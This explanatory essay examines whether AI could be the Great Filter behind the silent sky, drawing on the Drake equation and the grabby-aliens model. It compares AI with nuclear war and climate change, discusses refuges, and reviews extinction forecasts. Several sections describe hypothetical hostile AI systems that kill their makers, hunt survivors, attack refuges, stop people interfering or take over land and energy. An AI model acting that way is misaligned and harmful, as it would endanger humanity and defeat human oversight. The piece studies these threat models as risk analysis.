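N = R\* × fₚ × nₑ × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

In the Drake equation, N is the number of civilisations in the galaxy that are using radio now. The product of the first three factors, which are the rate of star formation, the fraction of stars with planets and the number of planets suitable for life around each of those stars, is about 0.1 a year. The next three are the chances that life, intelligence and advanced technology develop, and optimistic astronomers put their product at about 0.1. The last factor, L, is the number of years a civilisation keeps using radio. So N ≈ 0.01L, and if AI ends civilisations after 100 to 200 years, only one or two exist in the galaxy at a time.

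The result is very sensitive to exceptions, because L is an average. If one civilisation in a thousand escaped the filter and lasted 100 million years, L would rise above 100,000 years and N to about 1,000. AI would therefore have to end nearly every civilisation to explain the silence.

The rarity of intelligent life may explain the silence without AI. Garrett acknowledges that biologists put the chances of life and intelligence many orders of magnitude lower than astronomers do. If the product of these chances were a millionth instead of a tenth, civilisations would have to last ten million years on average for the galaxy to contain even one.

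### Why the AI should be visible

An AI that destroys its makers may survive them. The Great Filter has to explain why nothing spreads across the stars, but an AI that killed its makers to gather resources would probably spread. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, an essay on Gregory Lewis's website, argues against AI as the filter on the grounds that people have neither seen such an AI nor been wiped out by one.

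Garrett accepts that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space travel. In The Conversation, he describes how competing military AI systems could destroy one another along with everyone else. This would explain why we detect no alien civilisations, but only if it happened almost every time. It also differs from the outcome that Omohundro and Bostrom feared, in which one machine wins and keeps expanding.

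A model of expanding civilisations makes the objection more precise. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a fixed speed, visibly changes the regions it controls, prevents civilisations like ours from arising there, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. This definition depends on what a civilisation does, so it would cover a civilisation of machines.

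Robin Hanson and his colleagues designed the grabby aliens model partly to explain why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. Suppose life has to get through n very unlikely steps to reach our level. The chance of completing them all in time T is then proportional to Tⁿ. With six such steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Many stars will last much longer than the Sun, so most civilisations should appear far in the future, unless grabby civilisations expand to fill the universe first and leave no room for latecomers.

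Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that humanity's descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. People might not see them coming. Ignoring the expansion of space, suppose a civilisation a billion light years away spreads at 90 per cent of the speed of light. Its first light arrives after a billion years and its settlers about 110 million years later, so people here could see it coming only during that gap. At half the speed of light, the gap would be a billion years. Because slow expanders would be visible for so long before they arrived, Hanson and colleagues infer from the empty sky that any expanders must be fast.

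Under the model, even one other quiet civilisation could be active in our galaxy now only if fewer than about one in ten million quiet civilisations ever became grabby, assuming that they last a million years on average. If they lasted only 200 years, as Garrett suggests, the limit would be about one in 50 billion. So if AI systems that overthrow their makers go on to expand even occasionally, humans are probably alone in the galaxy.

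### What silence can reveal about resource-seeking

We see no sign of AI expanding through the galaxy, which is evidence against the combined claim that many civilisations have built AI and that such systems often expand visibly. If 1,000 civilisations in the galaxy had built AI long ago, and each had a 1 per cent chance of producing a machine that took over the galaxy, the chance that none did would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If only one civilisation had ever built AI, the chance would be 99 per cent, and the lack of visible expansion would be almost no evidence about the goals of such machines.

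People also couldn't have evolved in a region that an alien AI had already taken. The fact that none has taken Earth is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks, and it doesn't rule out that AI seeks resources.

Machines might also expand without using many resources. Ivliev argues that once a civilisation has self-extending industry in space, it needs few resources to send out probes that preserve knowledge and living things. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, a probe could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, a thousandth of the galaxy's age. Each probe might build only two or three more from local materials. Ivliev expects a rational AI to avoid uncontrolled copying because it would be dangerous, and contrasts this with Sergey Popov's proposal that rational AI might make large-scale expansion unattractive altogether.

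Quiet expansion of this kind would be hard to detect, but an agent that wanted unlimited resources would not behave this way. Bostrom's paperclip maker could have used the energy that stars radiate into space. The ordinary appearance of the stars is therefore better evidence against machines that use every available resource than against machines that only spread. Ivliev still counts the absence of probes near Earth as evidence that no such civilisation arose close enough to reach us, though astronomers have searched only a small part of the solar system for objects that size.

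### Famine without an enemy

Most people killed by a nuclear war would die from lack of food. According to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), smoke from burning cities and oilfields could enter the upper atmosphere, dim the Sun for years and ruin harvests. From their modelling, Xia and colleagues estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues expect less soot to form and spread, and therefore less severe effects.

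Even the worst of these estimates leaves nearly 3 billion people alive. Survivors could move, plant hardier crops or eat stored food, and their prospects would improve as the soot settled. Unlike soot, a hostile AI system might seek them out, read their plans and attack their stores, and it could grow stronger over time. Soares argues that it would also have a reason to continue attacking if it judged that survivors would build a rival.

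Climate change is in some ways closer to the AI case. People burn fossil fuels because energy is useful for almost any purpose, and the damage to the climate is a side effect that nobody wants. But people need the climate they are damaging, so, unlike a machine, they have a selfish reason to stop.

Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both consider the direct risk of extinction from climate change very low. Luke Kemp and colleagues reply that researchers have neglected the worst cases. For example, in one model, a type of low cloud breaks up if carbon dioxide reaches about 1,300 parts per million, adding 8 °C of warming, although the modellers stress the uncertainty.

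Nuclear war and climate change could also damage the institutions people would need to survive a later disaster. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins point out that cities quickly become uninhabitable without power and food deliveries, and that a world recovering from nuclear war might be unable to divert an asteroid. This indirect danger may be greater than the risk that either disaster would cause extinction directly.

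Other species would have a better chance of recovering from nuclear war or climate change than from an AI takeover. Life diversified again after five mass extinctions that each removed more than three-quarters of species, though it took millions of years. Self-sufficient machines could prevent such a recovery by continuing to use the land and sunlight that forests need. If the machines broke down for lack of spare parts, plants would grow over the data centres as they would over bombed cities.

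### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, offer a way to compare such different threats. To cause extinction, a threat has to get past prevention, then past people's response, and finally past the resilience of the survivors. The probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that a catastrophe begins, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. If these were 10, 20 and 1 per cent, p would be one in 5,000. An opponent that hunted survivors might raise e to 50 per cent, and p would then be one in 100.

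They classify each threat by how it gets past these defences:

- **Origin.** A natural threat needs no human involvement. If a few people trigger the harm, it is unseen when they don't foresee it, an accident when they foresee but don't intend it, and malicious when they intend it. For harm caused by very large numbers of people, the matching terms are latent, commons and conflict.
- **Scaling.** A large threat is global before anyone can respond. Leverage means that one or a few steps greatly multiply the damage, and cascading means that it grows through many smaller steps.
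- **Endgame.** A threat may reach everyone because it is everywhere (ubiquity), because people carry it with them (vector) or because someone pursues them (agency). It can also cause extinction indirectly, by ruining the environment (habitat) or by removing an ability that society needs (capability).

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classified the pandemic, the two nuclear wars and the hostile AI system in the table below. The other rows apply their definitions to threats they mention only briefly or not at all.

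| Threat | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered pandemic | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war, followed by nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
| A conventional war turns nuclear and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
| Climate change | Latent or commons | Cascading | Habitat |
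| Mirror bacteria escape from a laboratory | Accident | Cascading | Ubiquity |
| Someone releases grey goo on purpose | Malicious | Cascading | Ubiquity |
| Expanding aliens arrive | Natural | Large | Agency or habitat |
| An AI system kills people to stop them interfering | Unseen | Leverage or cascading | Agency |
| Machines outbid people for land and energy | Commons | Cascading | Capability |

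The classification of AI as an unseen threat is out of date. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues chose it because nobody knew of a machine-learning algorithm that could behave this way. After years of warnings and incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, an unintended AI catastrophe would better fit their definition of an accident.

An AI system could also reach everyone in more than one way. It would be an agency threat if it hunted people down, and a habitat threat if its factories overheated the planet, even if it never considered people at all. Nuclear winter is also a habitat threat, but it ends after some years, whereas the factories might keep running.

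### Where people could hide

Isolated shelters with their own food could protect people from a pandemic or a few years of failed harvests. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues report doubt about how much new shelters would help, because submarine crews, isolated peoples and existing shelters already provide some of this protection.

*No Place to Hide?* examines which places could best withstand nuclear war, asteroids, volcanic eruptions, large cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses, geomagnetic storms and pandemics. It finds no place resilient to all of them. Australia does best across the widest range, but even it would depend on continued trade and cooperation. Being an island and growing enough food are among the most common advantages. The study does not cover AI takeover, and neither advantage would necessarily help against an AI system that could travel and plan.

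Refuges work best when they fail independently. If each of ten refuges has an even chance of surviving a nuclear winter, whatever happens to the others, the chance of losing them all is about one in 1,000. But if there is a 60 per cent chance that a hostile AI system can find and destroy any refuge people build, the chance of losing them all is at least 60 per cent, however many they build, because the same ability would work against every refuge.

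Secrecy would help only if the system couldn't find the builders' plans or purchase records, or detect the refuge's heat. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues still think self-sufficient underground refuges may improve people's chances against a deliberate opponent, which seems reasonable if the opponent is weak or badly damaged. They also point out that a deliberate opponent could anticipate survival plans and respond to them.

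Settlements on other planets could protect people from a threat that covered the whole Earth, such as mirror bacteria. Garrett also recommends them as protection against AI. He argues that if one settlement lost control of its AI, others might survive and learn from the mistake, and that people could test dangerous systems in isolated outposts.

That protection depends on keeping the settlements separate. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so software could get there long before a warning did any good. Settlers would rely on computers to keep their air breathable. A settlement that cut its links to Earth would be harder to attack by radio, but it could then survive only if it made everything it needed. Garrett thinks a self-sustaining settlement may take many decades, possibly centuries, which is too late if superintelligence arrives first.

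### Comparing the odds

The best-known estimates come from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the following century at about one in six. AI accounted for most of this, at one in ten, followed by engineered pandemics at one in 30, while nuclear war and climate change were each about one in 1,000. Ord said the numbers were meant to show the right order of magnitude. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that Thorstad considers the estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics too high.

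A forecasting tournament between June and October 2022 brought together experts on these threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *The Precipice* had one author, whereas the tournament collected many forecasts and had participants discuss them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median results were:

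| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

A catastrophe here meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at about 2 per cent, and AI experts at 12 per cent.

The superforecasters also put the chance of nuclear war causing a catastrophe at 4 per cent, about twice their estimate for AI. Ord thought AI was a hundred times more likely than nuclear war to destroy humanity's long-term potential. These views conflict less than they appear to, because a nuclear war could kill a tenth of humanity and still leave billions to recover.

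The gap between experts and superforecasters is harder to explain away. *The Extinction Tournament*, a report on the results, says the organisers hoped that discussion and prize money would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together, but in most categories this did not happen. One reason may be that superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within a few years and often had similar past events to learn from, while human extinction has no precedent. Experts know more about the technology, but people who already worry about AI may be more likely to become experts on its dangers.

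Small disagreements also multiply in a long argument. If one person gives each step of a six-step argument like Carlsmith's a probability a third higher than another person does, their final estimates differ by a factor of about 5.6, which matches the gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters. They could differ this much without either finding any step absurd, and no single piece of evidence would settle their disagreement.

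These forecasts are now mostly of historical interest because participants made them before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a later survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published in 2024. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. The worry was therefore common among people who build AI, though being able to build a system doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on society.

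None of the totals measures how many researchers accept the argument from resources. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe three routes from AI to global catastrophe. People could use AI to fight more destructive wars, AI could speed up dangerous research in fields such as biology, or people could lose control of a system that pursued its own goals. Only the third requires the AI to seek power or resources for itself, so a forecaster could assign a high probability to an AI catastrophe because of the other two.
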